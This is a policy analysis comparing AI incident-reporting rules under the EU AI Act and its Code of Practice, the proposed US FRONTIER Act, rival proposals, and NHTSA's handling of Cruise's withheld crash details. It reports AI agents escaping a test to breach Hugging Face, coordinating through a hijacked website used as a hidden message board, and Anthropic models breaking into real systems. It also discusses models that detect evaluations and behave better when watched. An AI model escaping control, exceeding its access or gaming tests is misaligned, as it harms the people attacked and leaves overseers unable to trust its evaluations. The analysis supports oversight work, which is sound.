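Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 Serious Incident Reporting* lists these as death or serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment.

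This is broader than the American state laws, which generally require an injury or a catastrophe. But the definition is hard to apply to models because it is written for AI systems. A model is the trained program, while a system is the product someone builds around it, such as a chatbot or an agent with internet access. If a thief copies a model's weights, no system has malfunctioned and perhaps nobody has been harmed yet, although the theft may be the most dangerous thing that could happen to the company. If a model is found to be capable of attacking water plants but has not done so, no incident has occurred.

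The European Commission's most detailed guidance, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), does not settle the matter. It says that incident reports should give the authorities early warning of harmful patterns, but it concerns high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, whose main rules have been postponed to December 2027 or later. The Commission has also published guidelines on general-purpose models. Its *General FAQ* says that these are not legally binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

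The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that gives companies an accepted way to show they comply with the Act, fills some of the gaps. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Code turns "without undue delay" into deadlines for a first report, which start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

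| What happened | Deadline under the Code |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A company has ten days to report a death but only five to report a cyberattack, which looks odd. This is probably because the Code copied the deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days that the Act sets for high-risk systems, which the developers' guide *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting* summarises, and added the five-day deadline for models. The addition is valuable because the Act's list of four harms does not include cybersecurity.

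If OpenAI became aware of its agents' involvement on 18 or 19 July, the five days ended on 23 or 24 July. That is earlier than California's deadline would have been, but both deadlines depend on the developer noticing that its models were involved.

Companies also have to track some events that they don't have to report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the Code mentions near misses three times and the Act never does. Signatories must use information about near misses when they identify risks. If near misses suggest that a risk is no longer acceptable, a signatory must reassess its safety framework and update its report on the model. The AI Office can therefore learn of a near miss through the updated report, but only after the company has drawn that conclusion.

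A company that has not signed the Code can comply in another way. Christoph expects the Commission to send such companies more requests for information, which gives them some reason to sign.

### What OpenAI told the AI Office

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach but not the RubyGems incident, in which its agents had flooded a code registry with packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in September that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Independent security researchers had made the incident public. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit a security flaw.

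Euractiv also says that OpenAI did not report the case in which agents took over a German-language website and used it as a message board. Hennis had written ten days earlier that OpenAI had reported it. Euractiv is the better source because it questioned the Commission directly, but the disagreement shows how little outsiders can learn about confidential filings.

The website is a useful test of the definition whichever account is right. As Hennis observes, nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and a disused wiki filling up with agents' messages is hardly serious property damage. OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it didn't have to report the incident. Yet hundreds of agents coordinating through a hidden message board is an early sign that a regulator would want to hear about, and the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had also used one.

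The Hugging Face breach was the most serious of the known cases, and Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. In the online publication Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The definition depends on the resulting damage, so if agents escape a test and attack a company whose defences hold, there may be no listed harm to report, even though the developer has lost control in the same way.

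To make reporting easier, the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* reports the same assurance in the Commission's reporting template. This assurance is much weaker than the protection American pilots get. It stops the Commission from treating the report itself as a confession, but it does not waive fines for anything the report reveals.

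The report on Hugging Face does not seem to have given the EU much warning. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### Enforcement since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 providers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports that the requests were not simple, despite their title, "Simple request for information", and that they included additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models. Some requests dealt with copyright and training data. According to Soares's *Europe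 Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), those on safety asked how companies protect their models from security threats, let outsiders test them, and monitor them after release.

OpenAI and Anthropic later received requests about their own incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office had found the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response. Asking for the number of incidents is a good use of the power, because a company that gave the Commission only a partial count, as California's lawsuit alleges OpenAI gave the public, could be fined for that answer alone.

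*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Any fine is probably a long way off. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened its first cases under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, within months of the duties taking effect, but that none led to a fine in the first year.

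A formal case would have to settle whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises this question, and Stanciuc notes that the Act exempts research activities. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, centred on when a company places something on the market. On that view, the Act may not cover a model that was never released, even if the model attacked someone during testing.

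The Commission replies that the duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. The Act's text supports this well, since Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use, and the duty to notify can apply before a model qualifies. OpenAI's position is also weaker than if the attack had involved only research models, because one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was released on the day the attack began. But the main model involved was one that OpenAI did not intend to release, and a court could decide that the Act does not cover it.

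If the exemption did apply, the Act wouldn't cover the period when developers are most likely to discover unexpected dangers. The Commission's power to withdraw a model from the market has a similar gap, since it doesn't cover models that were never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider could also say it had shut down the offending model and moved to another. He suggests that regulators clarify which precautions they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

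Fining a large American company would also create political problems for the EU. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". If companies expect the Commission to back down, the 3% maximum fine will deter them less.

Staffing also constrains the AI Office. In July it had 145 people, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, and the Commission had asked for 38 more. Those numbers may be enough to send out questionnaires and read the answers, but they seem low for checking whether the answers are true. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare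 about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results.

### What an evaluation can reveal if the model suspects a test

The AI Office can demand the access it needs to verify a company's test results by running the tests again. But even an honest and competent evaluator can get a misleading result, because some models recognise that they may be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for example by giving it a chance to deceive someone.

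Suspicion this frequent could have improved the model's behaviour in nearly the whole test, although the figure does not show that it did. In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves in 20% of cases when it thinks a task is real and in 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, an evaluator will see misbehaviour in 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 20%, or about 1.8% of cases. The company could truthfully report that number, even though it would understate the misbehaviour rate on tasks the model thinks are real by a factor of about 11.

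An evaluator could get a better estimate by recording the model's suspicions. In 1,000 runs, the model would suspect nothing in about 40 and misbehave in about 8 of those, which matches the true rate of 20%. With so few cases, the estimate is rough, and anything from about 8% to 32% would be plausible. This method also relies on the model revealing its suspicions, usually in its written reasoning. If the model stopped writing them down, the test would look more natural even though the model was no less suspicious.

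Tests of ability suffer less from this problem when the model succeeds at a dangerous task. A model that breaks into a test network can do so, whether or not it detected the test. A failure is weaker evidence, because the model may not have used its full ability or the evaluators may not have found the right way to prompt it. The water-plant company could therefore report a successful attack with some confidence, but a failed one would be weak evidence of safety.

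A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse, because it may think nothing is at stake and take risks it would otherwise avoid. Anthropic's models broke into real systems after the company had told them they were in a simulation. An evaluator who sees reckless behaviour in a test can't be sure that the model would behave the same way in real use.

The Commission can address this by asking for more than the headline result. It could require companies to say how often a model suspected it was being tested, how its behaviour differed when it did, and what records of real use show. Its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic already cover reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A company that knew its model had suspected a test in 96% of cases, and left this out when the Commission asked, would risk a fine for an incomplete or misleading answer. If the Commission doesn't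 ask, the company may be able to comply by reporting only the favourable result.

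## The FRONTIER Act bill, which joins reporting fines to emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would give the federal government a power to stop dangerous models, like the one the European Commission already has, and would override the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Its full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act.

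The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would fine developers up to $1 million a day for withholding information. It would also require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It has no fine for causing harm or for running a model whose risks are too high.

The bill is far from becoming law. By early September it had only been referred to two House committees, according to *US HB9925* (2026), its entry in LegiScan's legislation tracker. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The sponsors will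 have to reintroduce the bill if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### What developers would have to report

The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents |
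| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Publish a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor, and send quarterly summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years | Hire a licensed verifier |

Ball and Ramakrishnan had recommended a spending threshold, but the bill uses one only to separate the tiers. A developer must pass the computing threshold to be covered at all. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise these thresholds but not lower them, which is a serious weakness because only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models that need less computing power.

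Section 4, which contains the reporting duties, mostly follows the state laws. A large developer would have to comply with its own published framework, as in California, and an independent auditor would check each year whether it had, as in Illinois. But the Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company that promised only to "consider appropriate measures" might fail to comply, depending on how demanding those requirements are.

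The bill's biggest improvement is in its definition of a critical safety incident, which drops California's condition that the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control must injure or kill someone to count. The reporting deadline is 72 hours, counted from the same point as in Illinois.

Under this definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach as a loss of control, without first working out whether its agents had been deceptive. The report would have been due by about 21 or 22 July, three days after its employees began to see signs of the escape. OpenAI could still have disputed the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill does not define, or whether its internal model had passed the computing threshold. In the sponsors' announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative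 Erin Houchin called the escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

The company would still not have to report the water-plant finding promptly, because it is not an incident. The finding would belong in the next quarterly summary if the company had assessed it. The bill does close one gap in California's law, because it defines catastrophic risk to include help with a "cyber weapon" that is not publicly available. That definition would cover a hacking ability that a criminal could direct step by step.

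### What a late report would cost

The maximum fine under section 4 is $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. If an incident report arrives 30 days late, the maximum is $30 million. SB 53 does not say how to count violations, so its maximum for the same delay might be $1 million.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $185 million a day, so $30 million is about four hours of revenue. A company that hid an incident for a year could owe $365 million, about two days of revenue.

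Counting fines by the day makes long concealment more expensive, but the benefit of concealment can also grow every day. Suppose a company of Anthropic's size protects 1% of its revenue by staying silent. It gains $1.85 million a day and risks at most $1 million a day, so it profits even if it is certain to be caught. If detection is certain, the maximum fine exceeds the gain only when silence protects less than about 0.5% of revenue. With a 10% chance of detection, that threshold falls to about 0.05%.

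The bill may strengthen enforcement more than it raises penalties. The US Attorney General could sue, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports. They could also ask for an injunction, a court order requiring the company to comply. An injunction would be more useful than a fine when a company can easily afford to pay and still refuses to file.

### Verifiers who judge whether the risk is acceptable

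The auditor in section 4 checks whether a company has kept its own promises. Section 5 adds a verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, to judge whether those promises and the company's practices are good enough. The Under Secretary would license the verifiers, and every very large developer would have to hire one.

Verifiers would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. This is a weak standard for a very profitable technology. Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits but has a 5% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the model passes. It would pass even if the developer skipped a $1 billion precaution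 that would halve the risk and prevent $25 billion in expected damage. Shavell's economic test would require that precaution because it saves more than it costs. The bill's definition compares only the totals, and it counts benefits to customers against harm to people who may never use the model.

At least every six months, the verifier must report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't hold back a bad report. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will carry out any recommended fixes, and the verifier has seven days to say whether those plans are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes the verifier's opinion and publish a redacted copy of the report.

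Between reports, the verifier must watch for changes. If new information or an emergent capability convinces it that an earlier finding of acceptable mitigation is no longer valid, it must file a supplemental report within seven days. This requirement is the bill's closest equivalent to a capability notice. It could cover the water-plant discovery, which none of the state reporting laws clearly covers.

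But the seven days start when the verifier reaches its conclusion, not when the engineer makes the discovery. The company must give the verifier access to records and staff "upon request", but nothing in section 5 clearly requires it to volunteer a surprising result. A good verifier would regularly ask broad questions, as the Commission could in Europe. If the company answered falsely or left the discovery out of a later response to the Under Secretary, it could face a fine.

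The fines in section 5 are for failing to hire a verifier, give access, respond to reports or publish them, and for misleading the Under Secretary in a response. They can also reach $1 million a day. Section 5 does not fine a developer for failing the verifier's standard, but the developer could be fined under section 4 if the failure also broke the developer's own framework.

The bill is less clear about whether a developer must make the fixes that a verifier recommends. It mentions "corrective action obligations" but specifies only a duty to describe what the company has done or intends to do. The Under Secretary would also have to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which may refer to developers, verifiers or both. The list of punishable violations also appears to contain a drafting error. It includes the subsection that lets state attorneys general opt in, which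 imposes no duty on developers, and omits the next subsection, which requires developers to keep assessment records for five years.

The verifier faces something closer to an outcome penalty. If the models it verified turn out to lack acceptable mitigation, the Under Secretary must revoke its licence unless it shows that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes, and that the developer was at fault for not making them. This is the kind of information-forcing rule Karkkainen describes, because the verifier can protect itself by pointing out problems.

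The risk of losing its licence should make a verifier less inclined to please the company that hires it, although it might also encourage verifiers to list every conceivable problem. But the bill gives verifiers immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed, unless the victim was killed or seriously injured and the plaintiff proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A careless verifier could therefore lose its business but would not have to compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

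Supporters see verifiers as a way around the problem that legislators can't write good safety rules for a fast-moving technology. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements that Trahan's office published, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues for a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, adds that verifiers can adapt, unlike fixed rules.

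The bill depends on a market for verifiers that barely exists. The duty to hire a verifier starts a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier with room for a client, so if no suitable organization applies, the duty never starts.

### Where a bad finding would lead

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This covers a company that truthfully reports a dangerous model but keeps running it. On the day the FRONTIER Act was introduced, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described another House bill that would also let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

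In the water-plant case, the verifier would learn of the hacking ability and decide whether it invalidated the earlier assessment. If the verifier judged that the ability posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then order the company to stop using the model or, for example, to let only its security team use it until better safeguards were in place. The Secretary could also act on an incident report or a quarterly summary, without waiting for a verifier.

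The company would owe up to $10 million a day if it disobeyed the order, but no fine for having built the model or for reporting what it could do. The maximum fine is only about 5% of daily income for a company with Anthropic's revenue, but a person who wilfully broke the order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

An order would start with a preliminary determination, and the company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. In an urgent case, the Secretary could skip that step.

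| Stage | What the Secretary needs | How long it lasts | Review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provisional order | A preliminary determination | Up to 45 days | A hearing within the Commerce Department, but no court except on constitutional claims |
| Final order | A written finding, with the facts behind it | 90 days, renewable on a new finding | A federal court in Washington, D.C. |

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Since a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, a literal reading would let the Secretary act as soon as such a chance existed, even if no disaster was close. A court might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning. The choice of reading matters for unexpected capabilities, because the water-plant model is dangerous from the day it acquires its skill, but months could pass before anyone tries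 to use that skill.

Section 8 covers some cases that the EU's powers do not, including models that a company uses only internally. An order also extends automatically to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not avoid the order by switching to a close copy.

The section also limits the government, because no federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk except by this procedure. The government could still use other laws to restrict a model for other reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, says that the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases based on unspecified criteria. A developer might reasonably prefer a written order with a deadline and a right of appeal to this.

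Emergency orders also weaken the reporting duties by making disclosure more expensive. Suppose a model earns $50 million a day and a finding would lead to a 45-day suspension. Disclosing the finding would cost the company $2.25 billion. If the company hid it for a year, in breach of a single duty, and was then caught, it would lose the same $2.25 billion and pay a fine of up to $365 million. Hiding the finding has the lower expected cost unless the chance of detection is above 86%.

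A partial order or a quick fix would reduce that cost, and a verifier with unrestricted access to the company's records would make detection more likely. Even so, the daily fine is far too small to make this company volunteer the finding if it expects a long suspension.

### What would happen to the state laws

Section 9 would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing or incident reporting. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The sponsors want one national standard instead of a patchwork of state laws.

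States would keep their general laws, so California could continue to sue OpenAI for unfair competition. They could apparently also adopt conduct standards or penalties for harm, since those are not among the three areas, but they could not require an outside audit to check compliance. States have mostly rejected such standards and penalties, and Congress would take over the kind of rule they have managed to pass.

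The bill's timing is also a problem, because the ban on state rules takes effect immediately, while the federal duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year after enactment. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked Congress to leave state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the gap could be permanent. If a court struck down the transparency duties, the ban on state rules might survive, because the bill does not tie one to the other. The post suggests adding a sentence to link them.

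ARI also objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. An employee could use the confidential channel that section 4 opens to the public, but only to report an incident, and the bill would not protect the employee from being fired for it. This is a major omission because the fines are so low relative to the gains from concealment.

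Earlier versions would have restricted state laws more. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers opposed a three-year freeze on state AI laws in the June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) also wanted narrower limits on state law, along with stronger federal powers, and thought Congress should not pass that draft unchanged. After the July revision, LawAI researcher Charlie Bullock called the FRONTIER Act the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere, though he still saw flaws. According to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan's November update would let more protective state laws stand. That would remove much of the remaining objection.

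### Anthropic's draft bill and a proposal for binding standards

Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

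There are reasonable arguments for both of the disputed features. Outside evaluations could begin sooner if nobody had to wait for a licensing system, and a judge could stop an official from blocking a model on weak evidence or for political reasons. Anthropic's June policy framework similarly suggested that an agency should not act on its own view of the danger. But Anthropic would benefit from a rule that made its models hard to block. Requiring proof in advance also gives companies a reason to disclose less, since the government would have to build its case largely from what they had told it.

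ARI wants a much stronger law. Its August paper, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, proposes binding federal safety standards that government examiners would enforce. ARI's main argument is that if companies can define safety for themselves, there are no standards. The proposal would cover developers that pass the computing threshold and spend at least $100 million a year on training.

Each developer would publish a framework that meets federal minimums in five areas: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, hacking, the automation of AI research, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. The regulator would update the minimums on a fixed cycle, drawing on companies' best practices and independent research, and could never lower the margin of safety. ARI expects this to stop companies from weakening their commitments whenever they like.

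Federal teams would test the models and inspect the companies, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Private verifiers could help later if enough good ones appeared, but only the government would decide whether a framework was adequate. ARI would not give verifiers legal immunity once the system relied on their work. Verifiers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could depend too heavily on one client. These rules protect against leniency better than those spelled out in the FRONTIER Act, which leaves most details to the Under Secretary.

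| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft | ARI's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who checks the developers | Private verifiers with a federal licence | Evaluators without a licence | Government examiners, possibly with private help later |
| How the government stops a model | By an order that can last 45 days before a court reviews it | By first convincing a court | By an order that lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it |
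| What happens to stricter state laws | Barred in three areas | Some overridden, with the wording under revision | Allowed |

ARI's 72-hour limit looks like the best of the three. The government could act before it had full proof, which it will rarely have for a newly discovered danger, and a judge would see the evidence within days instead of weeks.

The harder disagreement is over whether to fine developers for inadequate safeguards. ARI would penalize a developer that failed to meet the standards, while promising that "no developer is ever penalized for a truthful disclosure alone". The regulator could still use a company's truthful report of weak safeguards as evidence for a fine over the safeguards themselves. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by having no such fine, but this lets a company fail its verifier's assessment and carry on until the danger becomes imminent.

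ARI partly makes up for the weaker incentive to confess by requiring information on a schedule. Every quarter, developers would have to report how much of their AI research they had automated, including the share of computing power that AI systems used without supervision and the share of their output that humans had reviewed. Developers would have four business days to report any material change in automation between quarterly reports. The rule would give early notice of a change that could make every other danger grow faster, and examiners could check the figures against the company's records.

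The argument that nobody can write a standard for an unknown hazard is now weak for hacking in general, because developers and governments routinely test for it and ARI's plan would set a federal minimum standard. The argument is still strong for the skill in the water-plant case, which a standard hacking test could easily miss. ARI's examiners would have to raise the alarm immediately if they saw an imminent danger that the standards did not cover, but they might first have to hear about it from the engineer. ARI's plan would legally protect the engineer for disclosing a violation, but the engineer could find a new danger without finding a violation.

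## Cruise and the federal crash-reporting order for automated vehicles

In 2024 Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, agreed to pay about $2.1 million for leaving facts out of its accounts of a single crash in San Francisco. None of the money was for the way the car drove. The largest fine enforced a federal regulator's crash-reporting order, which is older and stricter than the new laws for frontier AI developers.

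### What companies have to report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued *Standing General Order 2021-01* in June 2021. The order names more than 100 companies, including carmakers, robotaxi operators and software suppliers. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls the speed but requires a human driver to stay fully engaged.

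Companies must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash was serious enough. Originally, a crash qualified if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag went off, a vehicle needed towing, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was involved.

The deadline starts when the company has "notice" of the crash. Notice can come from any source, such as a news story or a customer's complaint, and it counts even if the company has not verified the information. A company therefore can't gain time by investigating slowly, whereas an AI developer can under California's SB 53.

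A company that reports every crash on time complies with the order, however many crashes it has. But NHTSA uses the reports to look for safety defects, which can lead to recalls. For example, reports under the order prompted a preliminary investigation of how Tesla's Full Self-Driving software performs in poor visibility, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

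NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect in June 2025, relaxed several of the order's duties.

| | Original order, 2021 | Since June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for serious crashes | 1 day | 5 days |
| Follow-up report | On day 10, and after any month that brings new information | Only after a month that brings new information |
| Less serious crashes of automated driving systems | Monthly report | Monthly report, but not for some crashes with damage of $1,000 or less |
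| Driver-assistance crash whose only serious result is a tow | Report within 1 day | No report |
| Month with nothing to report | Company must confirm this | No report |
| Maximum fine per violation per day | $22,992 | $27,874 |

Most of these changes reduce paperwork with little downside, but the monthly confirmation was useful because a company that hid a crash and had nothing else to file would have had to submit a false statement every month. Now it can file nothing, and NHTSA can't tell whether it had no crashes or failed to report one.

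### What Cruise left out

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman on a San Francisco street and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car with no human driver. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software failed to detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles an hour before it stopped again.

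The next day Cruise described the crash to three regulators without telling any of them about the dragging. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes a video call with NHTSA that morning. Cruise's employees summarized the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. Cruise was asked to include "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" in the one-day report it filed that afternoon, but its account left out everything after the first stop.

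California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses self-driving cars, saw a video that ended when the car first stopped. It learned what happened next from another government agency, according to its suspension order (California DMV, 2023). The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services, heard by telephone that the car had stopped immediately on impact (Liedtke, Associated Press, 2023).

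NHTSA received the full video on 3 October, the DMV on 13 October and the CPUC on 19 October. Cruise's ten-day report to NHTSA repeated the omission, and the company did not correct it until 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*.

NHTSA therefore already had the full video when Cruise filed the incomplete report. The written account still matters, even though Cruise might have argued that it had hidden nothing from the agency. NHTSA receives thousands of reports and needs to know which ones deserve a closer look. It also publishes the written accounts, unless a company shows that they contain confidential business information.

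### Sanctions for the omission and for the driving

Four government bodies imposed sanctions. The DMV's was the only one that dealt with how the car drove.

| Sanction | Legal basis | For withheld information? | For unsafe driving? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits, 24 October 2023 | State vehicle regulations (13 CCR 227.42 and 228.20) | Yes | Yes |
| CPUC penalty of $112,500, June 2024 | Public Utilities Code 5378(b) | Yes | No |
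| NHTSA civil penalty of $1.5 million, September 2024 | Federal vehicle safety law (49 U.S.C. 30165) | Yes | No |
| Criminal fine of $500,000, November 2024 | Federal charge of giving NHTSA a false record to impede its investigation | Yes | No |

The California DMV said the attempt to pull over suggested that Cruise's cars might not respond safely when a crash involved a pedestrian. It also said the omission had made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) likewise cites both unsafe performance and misrepresentation.

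Cruise also paid for the harm itself, settling with the injured woman for $8 million, according to SFist (2024), a local news site. The threat of an ordinary injury claim therefore cost Cruise nearly four times the total of its three fines for breaching information duties.

The CPUC judged that Cruise had withheld information for 15 days and penalized it $7,500 for each day. This seems to have been the maximum under only one section of the law, although Claims Journal (2024), an insurance trade publication, reported that it was the maximum allowed. The CPUC had mentioned two other sections in an earlier ruling, and Liedtke reported that Cruise could face $100,000 a day, or $1.5 million in total. Cruise had first offered $75,000.

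NHTSA's penalty was probably close to the maximum for the two incomplete reports. Each day a report is incomplete counts as a separate violation. By 3 November the one-day report had been incomplete for 31 days and the ten-day report for 23, for a total of 54 violations. The maximum penalty would be $1.24 million at the 2021 rate and $1.51 million at the 2025 rate. NHTSA has not explained how it reached its figure, and the settlement also covered Cruise's earlier reports, four of which the company had to amend.

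The law also caps the total fine for a related series of violations, at about $115 million in 2021. Daily fines for a single incomplete report would take more than 13 years to reach that cap, so the daily rate sets the maximum fine for a company that hides one crash for a month.

The criminal case ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors filed a charge but will not pursue it if Cruise keeps to the terms for three years. Cruise admitted the offence and must run a compliance programme and report on it every year. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for investigating itself, publishing the results and parting with the employees responsible, but it offered this cooperation only after learning that the government was investigating. Kaplow and Shavell's argument about timing would justify reducing the penalty only slightly for this cooperation, because the authorities already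 had the video and the false report.

### What changed Cruise's behaviour

Cruise made its biggest changes before any of the fines. After the DMV suspended its permits in October 2023, the company stopped driverless operations nationwide. It then recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Fortune (2024). It corrected its report to NHTSA ten days after the suspension, almost 11 months before it agreed to the NHTSA penalty.

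Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and GM said it would cut spending on Cruise by hundreds of millions of dollars in 2024, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Faces Hefty Fine for Self-Driving Taxi ‘Cover-up’*. Fortune (2024) reported that by January 2024 Cruise had removed other leaders and laid off about a quarter of its staff, and the first fine came five months later.

The lost permits therefore look much more important than the fines. The prospect of criminal charges may also have helped, since it gave Cruise a reason to investigate itself and publish what it found. GM later ended the robotaxi business, but $2.1 million in fines is far too little to explain that decision.

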